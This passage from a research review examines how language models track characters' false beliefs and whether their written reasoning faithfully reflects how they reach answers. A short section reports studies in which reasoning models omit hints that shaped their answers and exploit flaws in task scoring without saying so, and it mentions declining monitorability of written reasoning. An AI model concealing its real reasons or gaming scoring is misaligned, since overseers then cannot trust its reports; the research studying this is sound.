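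They also found that the model encoded the pointer along different directions in the two sets of stories. The model seems to take the same steps in both, but a probe or steering direction found with one set might not work on the other.

### One slot for beliefs and facts

The lookback experiments trace how a model gets from a character to a drink, but they don't directly compare what a character believes with what is true. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (July 2026) makes this comparison with very short texts, such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." The model then completes either "Anna thinks the cup is" or "In fact the cup is".

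The researchers used three families of models: Qwen2.5, Mistral-7B and OLMo-2-7B. They searched for a few activation directions that were enough to change the answer when swapped, instead of swapping all the activations at a word. Replacing the activations along eight such directions with those from a text in which Anna believes the cup is red changed the model's answer from "blue" to "red". They call these directions the value slot.

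The model uses the slot for reality as well as for beliefs. Directions found with belief questions changed the answers to questions about reality almost as well, at 87% to 95% of their full effect in the main tests, and the same was true in reverse. The slot is a shared format, not a single place that holds one color at a time. The model still has to keep both colors available because it may be asked either question.

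The distinction between belief and reality is in the question. One test asked the model for the real color of a cup that Anna believed was blue. A second text was about what someone believed about a different object, with a different color such as green. Copying a few directions from the activations at the end of the second text into the first question changed the model's answer from the real color to "blue". If those directions had carried the color, the answer would have become "green". The reverse swap turned a belief question into one about reality. Both swaps worked in every case, and the model never answered with the color from the other text.

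The authors call these directions routers because they determine which of the two colors the model retrieves. The belief router and the reality router are largely separate, since using one in place of the other had at most 28% of the effect.

A search can find directions that change the answer when swapped, even though the model doesn't normally use them. The authors therefore also removed the routers from ordinary runs. Without the belief router, OLMo-2's accuracy on belief questions fell from 96% to 0%, and without the reality router, its accuracy on reality questions fell from 100% to 2%. Removing random directions had almost no effect. The results for Qwen were similar, though it made more errors before any removal.

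One experiment shows why a successful probe isn't enough to identify a representation of belief. A probe at the color word distinguished the sentence about Anna's belief from the one about reality with perfect accuracy. This is unsurprising, because the words "believes" and "in reality" come just before the color. But swapping the value slot at that word changed answers about belief and reality alike, so the information the probe found wasn't in the directions that controlled the color.

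The probe's result may still help connect the router with lookbacks. If the router is a kind of pointer, it needs an address to match, and the information at the color word could be that address. The authors consider it possible that the router is close to a pointer, but they haven't tested whether attention heads use it that way.

One of their checks failed. Inserting the belief router into a question that already asks about a belief should change nothing, but in Qwen it partly disrupted the answer. The texts are also much simpler than most false-belief stories, and nearly all the answers are colors.

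### Beliefs that the text doesn't state

The text about Anna states her belief. In other texts, the model has to infer a character's belief. For example, Anna and Ben each paint a cup, Carol sees only Anna do it, and the model is asked what color Carol thinks the cup is. Changing whom Carol saw changed Qwen2.5-7B's answer in 99% of cases. When the text had stated the belief, adding a sentence about who saw what almost never changed the answer.

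Stated and inferred beliefs seem to end up in the same slot. In models without instruction tuning (training to follow requests), directions found with one kind of belief had 74% to 97% of their full effect on the other. Transfer was less symmetric in the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, where directions from stated beliefs had only 47% of their full effect on inferred ones, while directions from inferred beliefs had 89% of theirs on stated ones. The authors think that inferred beliefs reach the slot by the kind of lookback that Prakash and colleagues describe, but they haven't traced that step in the activations.

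Second-order beliefs also seem to use this slot. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, directions found with first-order questions kept 90% of their effect on second-order questions. But the test appears to have used texts like "Ben thinks the cup is blue. Anna knows the cup is actually red", followed by a question about what Anna thinks Ben thinks. A model that made the common error of ignoring Anna and reporting Ben's own belief would also answer "blue", so the overlap may only mean that the model used Ben's belief both times.

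A better test, on Qwen2.5-14B, used texts about deception in which the real value, the first-order belief and the second-order belief all differ. The second-order question had its own router, and swapping it with the first-order router had no effect. The test covered only one model, and the paper presents the result as preliminary.

### Size, training and prompts

A model can have the mechanism needed to answer a belief question and still answer it wrongly. Without examples in the prompt, three models with about 3 billion parameters failed or were unreliable on the task about what Carol saw, while three with about 7 billion succeeded. With four examples in the prompt, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 87%.

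Instruction tuning has a similar effect. It raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on second-order questions from 9% to 94%, but the untuned model answered all of them correctly when the prompt led it through the two beliefs in turn. For first-order questions, the value slot was also in essentially the same directions before and after tuning. The training seems to have made the model use what it already had. Instruction tuning also raised Qwen2.5-14B's score on CausalToM stories about who can see whom from 43% to 91%, though Prakash and colleagues didn't compare the mechanisms before and after.

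Small changes to a story can lower a model's accuracy. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 88% on second-order questions about what someone wrongly thinks an object is like, but only 57% to 65% when the false belief was about where an object had been moved. On the questions about location, it mostly chose its answer based on the order in which the text mentioned the two places.

### Comparison with the symbolic methods

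Some parts of SymbolicToM have a likely counterpart inside the models, but its separate graphs for the characters don't:

| Part of SymbolicToM | Closest known counterpart in a model | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Node for a person, object or container | Ordering identifier | Swaps in three models, with up to three characters |
| Edge, such as "the celery is in the basket" | Identifiers of a character and object, stored at the word for the object's state | The same swaps |
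| Separate graph for each character | None found; believed and real values share a slot | Swaps in three model families |
| Choosing the graph for a question | Router at the end of the question | Swaps in three families, removal in two |
| Finding who witnessed an event | Lookback to the sentence about who can see whom | Swaps in three models; what it retrieves is uncertain |
| Graph for what Bob thinks Alice thinks | A second router | One model |
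| Deleting outdated edges | Unknown | Few of the test stories contain a change |

Even where parts of a belief graph correspond to something inside the model, the match is loose. A node in SymbolicToM identifies Alice by name, but an ordering identifier encodes only that she came first. An edge in the graph means that a character believes something, but the identifiers stored at "coffee" encode who put it in the cup.

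The models also seem to work out a character's beliefs later than SymbolicToM does. SymbolicToM updates its graphs before anyone asks a question. In the experiments with routers and lookbacks, the model stores the events with information about who was involved, then selects a character's view of them when it reaches the question. Zhu and colleagues' probes are consistent with this, because they read Noor's belief at the end of a statement about the milk. In this respect, the models are less like SymbolicToM than like RecToM, which builds only the perspectives needed to answer a question.

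These models can't quite delete earlier information, because later text doesn't change the activations of earlier words. In the celery story, the activations at "basket" don't change when Bob moves the celery to the box. The model has to retrieve the earlier location to answer where Alice thinks the celery is, and the later location to answer where it actually is. The BigToM swaps suggest that information about what the character noticed guides which location the model retrieves. CausalToM can't show how, because its characters never change what a container holds.

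## Does the written account match the process that produced the answer?

Outside researchers can't swap activations in GPT-5 or Claude, so they can study only text: a chain of thought or a summary of one, a belief record the model wrote on request, or its reply when asked why it gave an answer. They can still test whether this text is faithful by changing the text or the story and seeing what happens to the answer.

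### Ways to test an account

Suppose a model writes "Bob thinks Alice thinks the celery is in the basket" and then answers "the basket". There are three main ways to find out whether the answer depends on that line:

- **Edit the line.** Change "basket" to "box" and let the model continue from there. If it uses the line, it should now answer "the box". *Project Ariadne* (2026) describes this test for AI agents: replace one step with a contradictory one, rerun the agent from that point and compare the two answers.
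- **Remove lines.** Delete the line, or cut the record off early. If the answer stays the same, the model can reach it without the missing text, though it may still have used the text when it was there.
- **Predict new answers.** Change the story, work out from the account what the model should now answer, and compare. If the model answered "the basket" because Alice missed the move, keeping her in the room should change the answer to "the box".

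An edit can also make a model less sure of its answer without changing it. *LIFT* (2025), a method for training models to be more faithful, therefore measures how far the edit lowers the probability of the original answer:

effect = log P(answer | question, record) − log P(answer | question, edited record)

If the probability of "the basket" falls from 0.9 to 0.3, the effect is log 3, or about 1.1. This shows that the line matters, but the lost probability could have gone to "the box" or to "I don't know".

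When a model gives its reasons after its answer, only the prediction test works, because editing the reasons can't change an answer already given. But an account of sound reasoning predicts right answers, which a good model gives however it reaches them, so the test is most informative when the account predicts a mistake. ChatGPT's 2023 explanation of its celery answer predicts one. If ChatGPT reached its answer that way, it should have made the same mistake in other stories where one person moves something without another knowing.

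### An invented example

The numbers in this example are made up. Researchers give a model 100 second-order stories, each with two containers. The model writes a belief record for each story and then answers. The researchers change the record's line about what Bob thinks Alice thinks so that it names the other container, leave the story unchanged and ask for the answer again. The answer changes to the container in the edited line in 60 cases and stays the same in the other 40.

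Suppose researchers edit the written belief for each of 100 stories, and 60 answers change. They may conclude that the written belief can affect the answer, if few answers change for other reasons. To check this, they could reword the belief without changing its meaning. If 10 answers change anyway, the edited belief accounts for only about 50 of the 60 changes. The sample is also small, so the 95% confidence interval around 60% runs from about 50% to 69%.

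The editing test does not show that 60% of the original records were faithful. The edited record contradicts the story, which the original may not have done. The model may have worked out its first answer from the story alone, written the record to match, and followed the record only after it was edited.

The 40 unchanged answers also don't show that the other records were unfaithful. The model may have compared the edited line with the story and treated it as a mistake, or inferred the original belief from another line, such as "Alice left before the move".

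A second edit would make the test more specific. In the variant where Alice secretly watches through the window, editing the line about her own belief shouldn't change the answer about what Bob thinks she believes. If it does, the model is probably using her actual belief in place of Bob's view of it, which is a common error.

### Do models follow their own records?

Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Chain*, ran edit tests on twelve models, though the tasks did not involve beliefs. They chose tasks in which a fixed rule determines the answer from a written record. In one, the model grades a chemistry answer by marking each item on a weighted checklist true or false and adding up the score, so flipping an item implies exactly one new score. The other records were answers to sub-questions for fact-checking, queries for checking a statement against a table, and traces of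 a short program's variables.

In the table below, the first number is how often a model's answer agreed with its own record. The second is how often it agreed with the record both before and after the edit:

| Agreement (%) | Grading | Fact-checking | Tables | Program traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70 → 64 | 81 → 59 | 47 → 35 | 60 → 43 |
| Qwen3-32B | 85 → 75 | 85 → 50 | 57 → 47 | 66 → 24 |
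| Qwen3-235B | 83 → 70 | 45 → 10 | 66 → 56 | 74 → 16 |

These larger models followed edited checklists fairly well, probably because they needed the checklist to work out the score. They often ignored edited program traces, perhaps because they could work out the output from the program itself. Ignoring a false trace may be sensible, but it means the original trace may not have determined the original answer either.

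If belief records work the same way, they should matter least in simple false-belief stories, which current models can answer without writing anything. They should matter more in the fourth-order questions from You et al., where extended thinking helped a lot. Nobody seems to have tested this by editing the records.

Somov and colleagues also found that models more often followed an edit that made a correct record wrong than one that corrected a mistake. Fixing an error in a model's belief record therefore may not improve its answer.

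Even when an answer changes to match an edited step, the test may overstate how much the model relied on the original step. In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) compared text edits with activation swaps on the same problems. Each problem was a chain of two to six lookups in a list of made-up facts, and the model wrote down the result of each lookup. With Qwen3-4B, editing a result in the text produced the predicted new answer in 88.2% of cases, while swapping the activations at that result did so in 76.9%. The gap was largest for the shortest chains, at 20 percentage points.

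They conclude that text edits give an upper bound on faithfulness. But the activation swaps may also have missed some effects, because they replaced activations only from one layer onward. Even when the swap targeted the fact a step relied on, only 83% of answers changed.

The smaller Qwen3-1.7B depended less on its written steps. Swaps changed its answer as predicted in 68.4% of cases with two lookups and 29.7% with six, so longer written reasoning isn't always more faithful.

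A model may also settle on an answer before it writes out its reasons. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) cites several studies in which models appeared to do this and then rationalise the answer. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) uses probes to compare when the answer becomes readable in the activations with when it appears in the text.

### Belief records scored sentence by sentence

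*Understanding Artificial Theory of Mind* (Nickel, Schrewe and colleagues, 2026) examines faithfulness in false-belief tasks. Its 1,088 questions cover seven scenarios and up to ten altered versions of each. Five of the alterations, including the transparent container, come from Tomer Ullman. The five new ones include an object that changes by itself, such as a mango that ripens, and a warning from someone known to lie.

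They also annotated what the main character believes after each sentence, allowing several answers where the text is ambiguous. In one story, Esther finds an opaque bag that contains sweets but is labelled "vegetables". Until she reads the label, her belief about the contents is "unknown", and afterwards it is "vegetables". A model that writes "sweets" and then "vegetables" gets the final answer right, but wrongly attributes knowledge of the sweets to Esther at the start.

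Six open-weight models from 2023 and 2024 answered the questions, both directly and after writing a belief for each sentence. These are their average scores on false-belief questions:

| Type of story | Direct answer (%) | With belief record (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 67.2 | 89.6 |
| Someone known to lie gives information | 36.1 | 61.1 |
| Irrelevant details added | 66.7 | 78.6 |
| Transparent container | 38.9 | 43.5 |
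| Object is *on* the container instead of *in* it | 32.9 | 24.2 |
| Object changes by itself | 55.7 | 43.6 |
| Character infers the contents from the giver's knowledge of their tastes | 37.6 | 25.5 |
| All false-belief questions, including types not shown | 49.9 | 53.8 |

The differences between types are uncertain because, judging from the percentages, each model answered at most 14 false-belief questions of each type. However, the newer models that de Haan and colleagues tested also had trouble with transparent containers and with objects that lay on things.

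Nickel and colleagues count a belief record as correct if it goes through the annotated beliefs in order and ends with the right one. It may skip repetitions but not a change of belief. They then measure faithfulness by how strongly correct records go together with correct answers:

φ = (n₁₁n₀₀ − n₁₀n₀₁) / √(R₁R₀A₁A₀)

Here n₁₁ is the number of questions where the record and the answer are both right, n₀₀ the number where both are wrong, n₁₀ the number where only the record is right, and n₀₁ the number where only the answer is right. R₁ and R₀ are the numbers of right and wrong records, and A₁ and A₀ are the numbers of right and wrong answers. The coefficient φ is 1 if the record and answer are always right or wrong together, and 0 if their correctness is unrelated.

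The φ scores ranged from 0.306 for Yi-34B to 0.584 for Llama 3 70B. Nickel and colleagues call a model faithful if its φ is at least 0.4, and Yi-34B and Vicuna (0.342) scored below that. They conclude that the models are mostly faithful and tend to fail because their intermediate steps are wrong.

But φ can be high even when answers don't depend on records. Suppose, again with made-up numbers, that a model gets 90% of records and 90% of answers right on 100 easy questions, and 20% of each right on 100 hard ones, and that within each group the two are independent. Over all 200 questions, both are right in 85 cases, both are wrong in 65, only the record is right in 25, and only the answer is right in 25. This gives a φ of 0.49, which would count as faithful, although the correlation arises only because some questions are harder than others.

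Conversely, φ can fall even when the model used its record. If the model wrote "sweets" and then "vegetables" for Esther's bag and took its answer from the last entry, the answer depends on the record. The case still lowers φ, because the record is wrong and the answer is right.

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) distinguishes behavioral faithfulness, which can be assessed from a model's output, from mechanistic faithfulness, which requires interventions. By this distinction, Nickel and colleagues measured only behavioral faithfulness. Their annotations would suit an edit test well because they specify which beliefs a story allows after each sentence, and therefore which replacements would be wrong.

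### Stated and revealed reasons

A model's choices can also reveal reasons that differ from those it gives. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) asked models to choose between two options, such as two drugs, and to name the attribute that mattered most. Each drug was low, medium or high in efficacy, adherence, safety and durability. Other choices concerned policies and software. The researchers fitted a formula to the choices:

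log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + Σ βᵢdᵢ

Here p is the probability that the model chooses option A, dᵢ is how many levels better A is than B on attribute i, and βᵢ is the weight of that attribute. Suppose efficacy has a weight of 1.5, safety has a weight of 1, and the options are equal on every other attribute. If A is one level better on efficacy and B is two levels better on safety, efficacy adds 1.5 in favor of A and safety adds 2 in favor of B. If β₀ is 0, the formula predicts that the model will choose B, mainly because of safety.

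Across four models, each with and without extended reasoning, the formula correctly predicted 80.4% of new choices. The model named the attribute the formula identified in only 61.0% of cases.

The second figure probably makes the stated reasons look worse than they are. When the formula predicts the wrong option, its main reason favors the option the model rejected, so the model is unlikely to give that reason. If models never gave such reasons, stated and inferred reasons would match in about 76% of the cases where the formula predicted the choice correctly. Disagreement was also rarer when one attribute clearly dominated. In the quarter of cases where the main reason for the model's choice was clearest, the stated reason differed only 11% of the time.

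Freedman and Toni then examined 314 cases in which the two reasons differed. Removing the attribute that the formula identified changed 59.2% of the choices, while removing the one the model had named changed 36.0%. So the formula identified an attribute that affected the choice more often than the model did, although the model's stated reason sometimes mattered too. These were artificial choices between two options, and attributing beliefs to characters may work differently.

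Models can also leave out a reason. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, a 2025 paper by Yanda Chen and colleagues, added hints to questions and selected cases where the hint had changed the model's answer, to check whether the written reasoning mentioned the hint. De Haan and colleagues conclude from this research that reasoning models only sometimes state their real reasons. Omissions were especially common when models exploited a flaw in how a task was scored and didn't need written reasoning to do so.

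### What different kinds of accounts explain

How much a belief record explains depends on how the system uses it:

| How the system uses the account | What the account explains | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| A program computes the answer from it | The system's answer | Why the model wrote it, and how the model would answer alone |
| The model writes it, then answers with the story still available | The answer, as far as the answer depends on it | Whether the model worked from the story instead |
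| A verifier chooses it from several traces | Why the system preferred one answer to others | Whether the trace produced the answer it came with |
| The model or a researcher writes it after the answer | Possibly the answer, but this needs testing | Whether it predicts answers to changed stories |

ToM-LM belongs in the first row because a model checker computes its answer from a formula. Changing the formula changes the answer whenever the logic requires it. But the formula doesn't explain GPT-3.5's direct answers, which were wrong more often. Somov and colleagues found a similar benefit. When a tool computed the final answer from the record, answers mostly stopped diverging from edited records.

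DEL-ToM belongs in the third row. Its verifier gives higher scores to traces with correct steps, and these scores help determine which answer the system returns. But even when the steps in a trace are correct, the model may have reached its answer some other way.

Selecting for correctness can also make a model look more faithful than it is. Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, measured this on arithmetic problems, where they could compute the right answer after any edit. They compared how often the model's answer changed appropriately over all problems with how often it did so over those it had originally solved. The difference is:

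gap = Cov(A, C) / P(C = 1)

Suppose half of 100 problems are easy and half are hard. Before the edit, the model solves 90% of the easy problems and 40% of the hard ones. After the edit, its answer changes appropriately on 80% of the easy problems and 40% of the hard ones, or 60% overall. If solving a problem and responding appropriately to the edit are unrelated within each group, the rate of appropriate changes among the 65 problems it solved is about 68%, because most of those problems are easy.

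With GLM-5.3, the gap was 7.4 points. Differences in the number of arithmetic operations accounted for 43% of it, and the rest is unexplained. Selecting correct answers may therefore favor faithful traces somewhat, but it doesn't show that any particular trace is faithful. Pan and Pan recommend including wrong answers whenever researchers can also measure the response to an edit in those cases.

A search of arXiv found no study that turns a model's own reasoning about beliefs into a formal account afterwards and then tests that account by causal intervention, though one may exist elsewhere. Freedman and Toni used a similar method, fitting a formula to past choices and then removing attributes, but those choices don't involve characters' beliefs. Prakash and colleagues' lookback experiments do concern beliefs and intervene on activations, but they test an algorithm the researchers proposed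 rather than a formal version of reasons the model gave.

Researchers could combine the two approaches by asking a model for its reasons after it has answered, translating them into a belief graph, and using the graph to predict how specific changes to the story will affect the answer. In an open-weight model, they could also swap the activations at the words describing what Alice saw and check whether the answer changes as the graph predicts.

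### Using an unfaithful account to check an answer

An unfaithful account can still help someone check an answer. If a model answers "the basket" and adds that Alice left before the move and that Bob saw her go, a reader can compare both claims with the story. If they match, they support the answer regardless of how the model found it, just as a proof can establish a theorem that its author first guessed.

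*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) argues that people who ask "Why did you say that?" usually want reasons that, if true, would make the answer sensible, and a record of the internal computation wouldn't give them those reasons. On this view, the fact that language models don't report their activations doesn't show that they can't explain themselves.

Such reasons are enough when the reader can check them independently. A false-belief story is short, so the reader can easily check who was in the room. Checking is harder for the dialogues between a searcher and a director that Kowalyshyn and Scheutz studied, because some of what happened was visible only on video. A plausible but unfounded belief in the record could then also mislead the reader about the answer.

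Checking one answer also doesn't show how the model will handle the next story. A model that always names the first container may give a flawless account of the celery story, but it will fail when the right answer is the second container. To predict this failure, we need to know how the model reached its answer. People who monitor a model's reasoning for signs of unwanted behavior need to know this too, and OpenAI reported in September 2026 that the monitorability of GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning had decreased.

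## Can different belief descriptions explain the same answers equally well?

Suppose a model answers every question about the celery story correctly. It may be working out who believes what, layer by layer, or it may be following a much simpler rule. Under that rule, it finds which of the people named in the question left the room first and reports where the celery was at that moment. If none of them has left, it reports where the celery is now. The model can follow this rule without representing anyone's beliefs, by keeping track of who left and when.

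### Two rules for the celery story

The departure rule gives the right answer to all four belief questions about the original story. The last two columns of this table are for the variant in which Alice, after leaving, watches the move through a window without Bob noticing:

| Where is the celery, according to... | Nested beliefs | Departure rule | Nested beliefs, Alice peeks | Departure rule, Alice peeks |
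|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Basket | Basket | Box | Basket |
| Bob | Box | Box | Box | Box |
| Alice, as Bob sees it | Basket | Basket | Basket | Basket |
| Bob, as Alice sees it | Basket | Basket | Box | Basket |

The two rules would give the same answers on a thousand copies of the original story with new names and vegetables. With the peek added, their answers differ on two questions. Alice now knows that the celery is in the box and that Bob knows this too, but the departure rule still gives "basket" for both questions.

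The celery example's opening question, about what Bob thinks Alice thinks, doesn't distinguish them even then, because Bob is unaware of the peek. But it does catch the common error of reporting Alice's own belief, so whether a question is a good test depends on which rival description it is meant to rule out.

Changing the departure rule to use the celery's location when all the named people last saw it would fix both errors. But the changed rule is in effect Sulc's rule for shared events, which wrongly gives "box" as the place where Bob thinks Alice thinks the celery is. To avoid that error, the rule would also have to record who knew that the other was watching, which amounts to tracking beliefs about beliefs.

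### How many layers a question needs

Questions also differ in how many beliefs they force anyone to keep apart. You and colleagues measure this with what they call effective order:

1. Take the chain of people in the question and all its beginnings. For "Where does Bob think Alice thinks it is?", these are "Bob" and "Bob, Alice".
2. For each, find the latest event that settles the belief in question.
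3. Count the different events.

If a question names k people and the settling events are s₁ to s_k, the effective order is

r = |{s₁, …, s_k}| ≤ k

In the original celery story, Bob's move determines what Bob thinks, and Alice putting the celery in the basket determines what Bob thinks Alice thinks. Two events are involved, so r is 2, the same as the order in the wording. "Where does Alice think Bob thinks it is?" sounds just as hard, but r is only 1 because a single event, Alice putting the celery in the basket, determines both what Alice thinks and what she thinks Bob thinks.

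You and colleagues applied this count to the highest-order questions of three existing tests. One of them, ExploreToM, is a 2025 test with program-generated stories. A question has full effective order if r equals k:

| Test | Order by wording | Questions | Mean effective order | Full effective order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToMi | 2 | 1,998 | 1.36 | 36.2% |
| ExploreToM | 2 | 3,298 | 1.07 | 6.6% |
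| Hi-ToM | 4 | 120 | 2.07 | 2.5% |

In Hi-ToM, a layer of belief most often disappears because an added person saw the same event as the people already in the chain. In other cases, people left at different times but nobody moved the object in between, or one remark determined several beliefs at once. 85% of the fourth-order answers match either the answer to a shorter version of the question or the object's real location. The fourth-order Hi-ToM scores of DEL-ToM and Sulc's network are therefore weak evidence of whether those systems can distinguish four layers of belief.

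Full effective order doesn't exclude every shortcut, as You and colleagues point out. In the celery story, for example, the question of what Bob thinks Alice thinks has full effective order, yet the departure rule answers it correctly with or without the peek.

The measure also doesn't count the steps a respondent has to take. The solver in HopTrace, a method from You et al., is a program that answers nested questions from a list of events and who was aware of them. It searches for the settling event of each chain separately but takes its answer only from the last search, so it could skip the shorter chains and still be right.

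Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-32B seem to do something similar when they succeed. The researchers hid one paragraph of the story at a time from the question and answer. Hiding the paragraph that settles the whole chain made the right answer more than 100,000 times less likely on average, while hiding one that settles a shorter chain typically cut the right answer's probability by less than half. When the models wrongly gave the answer to a shorter question, they depended on that question's paragraph in 81% and 90% of cases, and hardly at all on the one they needed. So these models look up one event, and their errors come from looking up the wrong one. These results show little sign that the models build the belief up from Bob to Alice, although You and colleagues don't rule out intermediate steps in the activations.

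The scores are consistent with this. On questions of second order and above that have full effective order, Gemma was right 64% of the time and Qwen3 56% when a simpler question had the same answer. When no simpler question had the same answer, both models were right about 10% of the time.

A high multiple-choice score is also compatible with more rival explanations than a high open-ended score, because a model can use the options to eliminate answers. Claude Opus 5.5 answered 34.0% of 900 questions correctly in its own words and 92.4% when choosing from seven options, while GPT-6 Sol rose only from 55.4% to 58.3%.

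In HopTrace, the language model only writes the list of events, including who secretly observed whom, and the solver works out the answer from that list. Without extended thinking, four models averaged 70.3% on fourth-order questions with HopTrace and 39.3% with a chain of thought. When You and colleagues replaced the ordered records with plain sets of witnesses, which can't represent Alice at the window, average accuracy over all the narrative questions fell by 23.5 points.

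### Wording and familiar puzzles

The departure rule is an invented alternative, but researchers have also tested simpler explanations based on patterns that models could have learned in training. In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) ask how much of false-belief reasoning a system can learn from the statistics of language. They gave 41 open-weight models 192 short passages in which one character moves another's object while the owner is either present or absent. Each passage ends with an unfinished sentence, such as "John thinks the book is in the". The researchers compared the probabilities that each model assigned to the object's original and new locations.

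The passages also varied in which place came first and last, so a model couldn't succeed just by naming the first or most recent one. For 14 of the 41 models, the probabilities still shifted in the right direction depending on whether the owner had been present. The best model, a 13-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, chose the right place in 74.5% of passages, compared with 82.7% for people. The average across all models was 56.4%, and a tenfold increase in size was associated with a gain of about 8 points.

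Both people and models were more likely to name the object's old location after "John thinks the book is in the" than after "John looks for the book in the". People often say "thinks" when the belief is doubtful or false, and a model can learn this association from text. The association favors the right answer in false-belief stories, even if the model hasn't noticed that John was away, and the wrong answer in the other stories. The wording effect in people was near the middle of the range for models, but the effect of what John saw was larger in people than in any model. Trott and colleagues therefore conclude that language statistics could explain the wording effect but, judging by these models, not the effect of what John saw.

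This is fairly good evidence against one family of shortcuts in the 14 models, but not against the departure rule, because a system that tracked only whether the owner was present for the move would answer correctly on every passage. The study also left out closed models such as GPT-5 and had no written reasoning step, so it is a poor guide to what current models do.

*Beyond Memorization* (Gabay, Stanovsky and Peterfreund, 2026) tests a different rival explanation, that models recognise a familiar puzzle and apply its known solution. It uses ten-person puzzles like the one about muddy foreheads. In one new version, the model plays one of ten gymnasts. A coach gives each gymnast a list of the others who reached the final, announces that at least q gymnasts did, and then asks in rounds whether anyone knows their own result.

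When everyone's list covers all the others, there is a short formula. A gymnast who sees m finalists on her list can work out her own result in round

m − q + 2

When q is 1 and you see one finalist, the formula gives round 2. If you aren't a finalist, the finalist you see has none on her list and knows in round 1 that she must be one. If she doesn't know in round 1, you must be a finalist too. A model that has learned the formula can answer without considering what anybody thinks.

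The formula fails if the lists are incomplete. If your name isn't on her list, she can't know her own result in round 1 whatever yours is, so you learn nothing from her answer. You then have to go back to the possible worlds, 1,024 of them at the start, and remove those that each announcement and answer rules out. That procedure also works with complete lists, so someone who used it for those would already have a method for incomplete ones.

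Most of the models did well with complete lists on both the classic and new puzzles, so they weren't just reciting a memorised text. With incomplete lists, accuracy dropped sharply for all of them, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gabay and colleagues take this as a sign that the models had relied on the pattern. They acknowledge that the incomplete version is also harder, and a model that eliminates worlds but makes occasional slips might show a drop too. These puzzles are about what people know, so the results aren't direct evidence of how models handle false beliefs. GPT-5 did better on the new incomplete puzzles than on the classic ones, perhaps because the familiar wording led it to the familiar solution.

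### Logging a model's thoughts

Another question is whether a single right description exists. The philosopher David Chalmers is optimistic that we can at least make progress toward one. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he proposes that researchers explain AI systems by their propositional attitudes, which are attitudes toward a statement, such as belief, desire or a degree of confidence. Finding that the concepts "celery" and "basket" are active isn't enough, because the model could be judging that the celery is in the basket, supposing it for the sake of argument, or aiming to put it there.

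His central challenge is thought logging, which means building a system that takes the computational facts about a model and lists its attitudes over time. His sample log for a chess program contains the goal of winning, a judgment with confidence 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, the goal of making that move, and the move. A log of the celery story would record the model's attitudes, so Alice's belief would appear only inside an entry, such as "the model judges with confidence 0.9 that Alice thinks the celery is in the basket." A belief trace contains Alice's belief but leaves out the model's judgment that she holds it.

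To write such a log, we need a theory of what makes an internal state mean one thing rather than another. Chalmers describes two common ideas. One is that a state represents whatever it carries information about, which probes try to detect. The other is that a state represents whatever the system uses it for, which steering and swaps test. He notes that theories based on use alone often don't settle what a state means, and that philosophers increasingly combine the two ideas.

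The departure rule shows how a state's meaning could remain unclear even with evidence about what information it carries and how the model uses it. Suppose researchers find a state that is active when the celery was in the basket as Alice left, and changing it changes the model's answer about where she will look. They could record the state in the log as "Alice thinks the celery is in the basket" or "the celery was in the basket when Alice left". In ordinary false-belief stories, both descriptions fit the state's information and its use equally well.

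*Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?*, an abstract for a 2026 philosophy and psychology conference, turns this kind of worry into a general objection. In the tradition Chalmers draws on, a system has the beliefs and desires that the best interpretation of its behavior and internal organisation assigns to it. Willard Van Orman Quine and Donald Davidson argued decades ago that several incompatible interpretations may be equally good. If so, there is no unique list of thoughts to recover, and any log of the system's thoughts depends partly on choices the interpreter made beforehand.

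It helps to separate three situations, which call for different responses:

- **The rivals agree so far but would disagree about some other story.** The two celery rules are like this, and the peek settles the matter.
- **The rivals agree about every story but work differently inside.** RecToM could build all its perspectives before it sees the question, as SymbolicToM does, and still give the same answers. Only evidence about the process could tell us which version we had.
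- **The rivals agree about everything, inside and out.** This is the situation the objection is really about, and no experiment would help.

Most disagreements about language models today seem to be of the first two kinds, meaning that researchers still have stories to try or activations to swap.

### Constraints and internal evidence

The abstract proposes two solutions. One is to reject the idea that beliefs are whatever the best interpretation attributes, and the other is to defend constraints strict enough to leave only one interpretation. Constraints do help in simple cases. If a model predicts that Alice will look in the basket, it may represent her as wanting the celery and believing it is there, or as wanting to avoid the celery and believing it is in the box. Requiring that people usually want what they look for rules out the second reading.

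But a constraint can also rule out the true description. Some models' answers suggest that the model judges that Mary doesn't know about the mould, yet expects her to report it. If we require ideal rationality, we can't attribute both to the model. We would have to reinterpret one of the answers, although the simplest account is that the model contradicted itself.

Internal evidence can also help decide between belief descriptions, and Chalmers's project allows it. Davidson's interpreter may use only behavior, whereas David Lewis, in a 1974 version of the problem, allowed all the physical facts about the person. For an open-weight model, researchers have the computational equivalent of those facts. The lookback experiments are a modest example, since swapping a sentence about who can see whom changed the answer, and the departure rule does not use such a sentence. Edit tests on written beliefs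 can also narrow the options, but only for models that depend on what they write.

Researchers then have to decide when an internal state deserves to be called a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four standards: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. They wrote them for a model's own beliefs, meaning what the model itself takes to be true, not for beliefs it attributes to somebody else. The last column is an adaptation to Alice:

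| Standard | For the model's own beliefs | For beliefs it attributes to Alice |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The state tends to match the truth | It matches what Alice would believe, even if that is false |
| Coherence | It fits the model's other beliefs | It fits Alice's other beliefs, but may conflict with the model's own |
| Uniformity | The model encodes beliefs about different subjects in the same way | The encoding is the same for other characters, objects and stories |
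| Use | The model's answers depend on it | Its answers about Alice depend on it |

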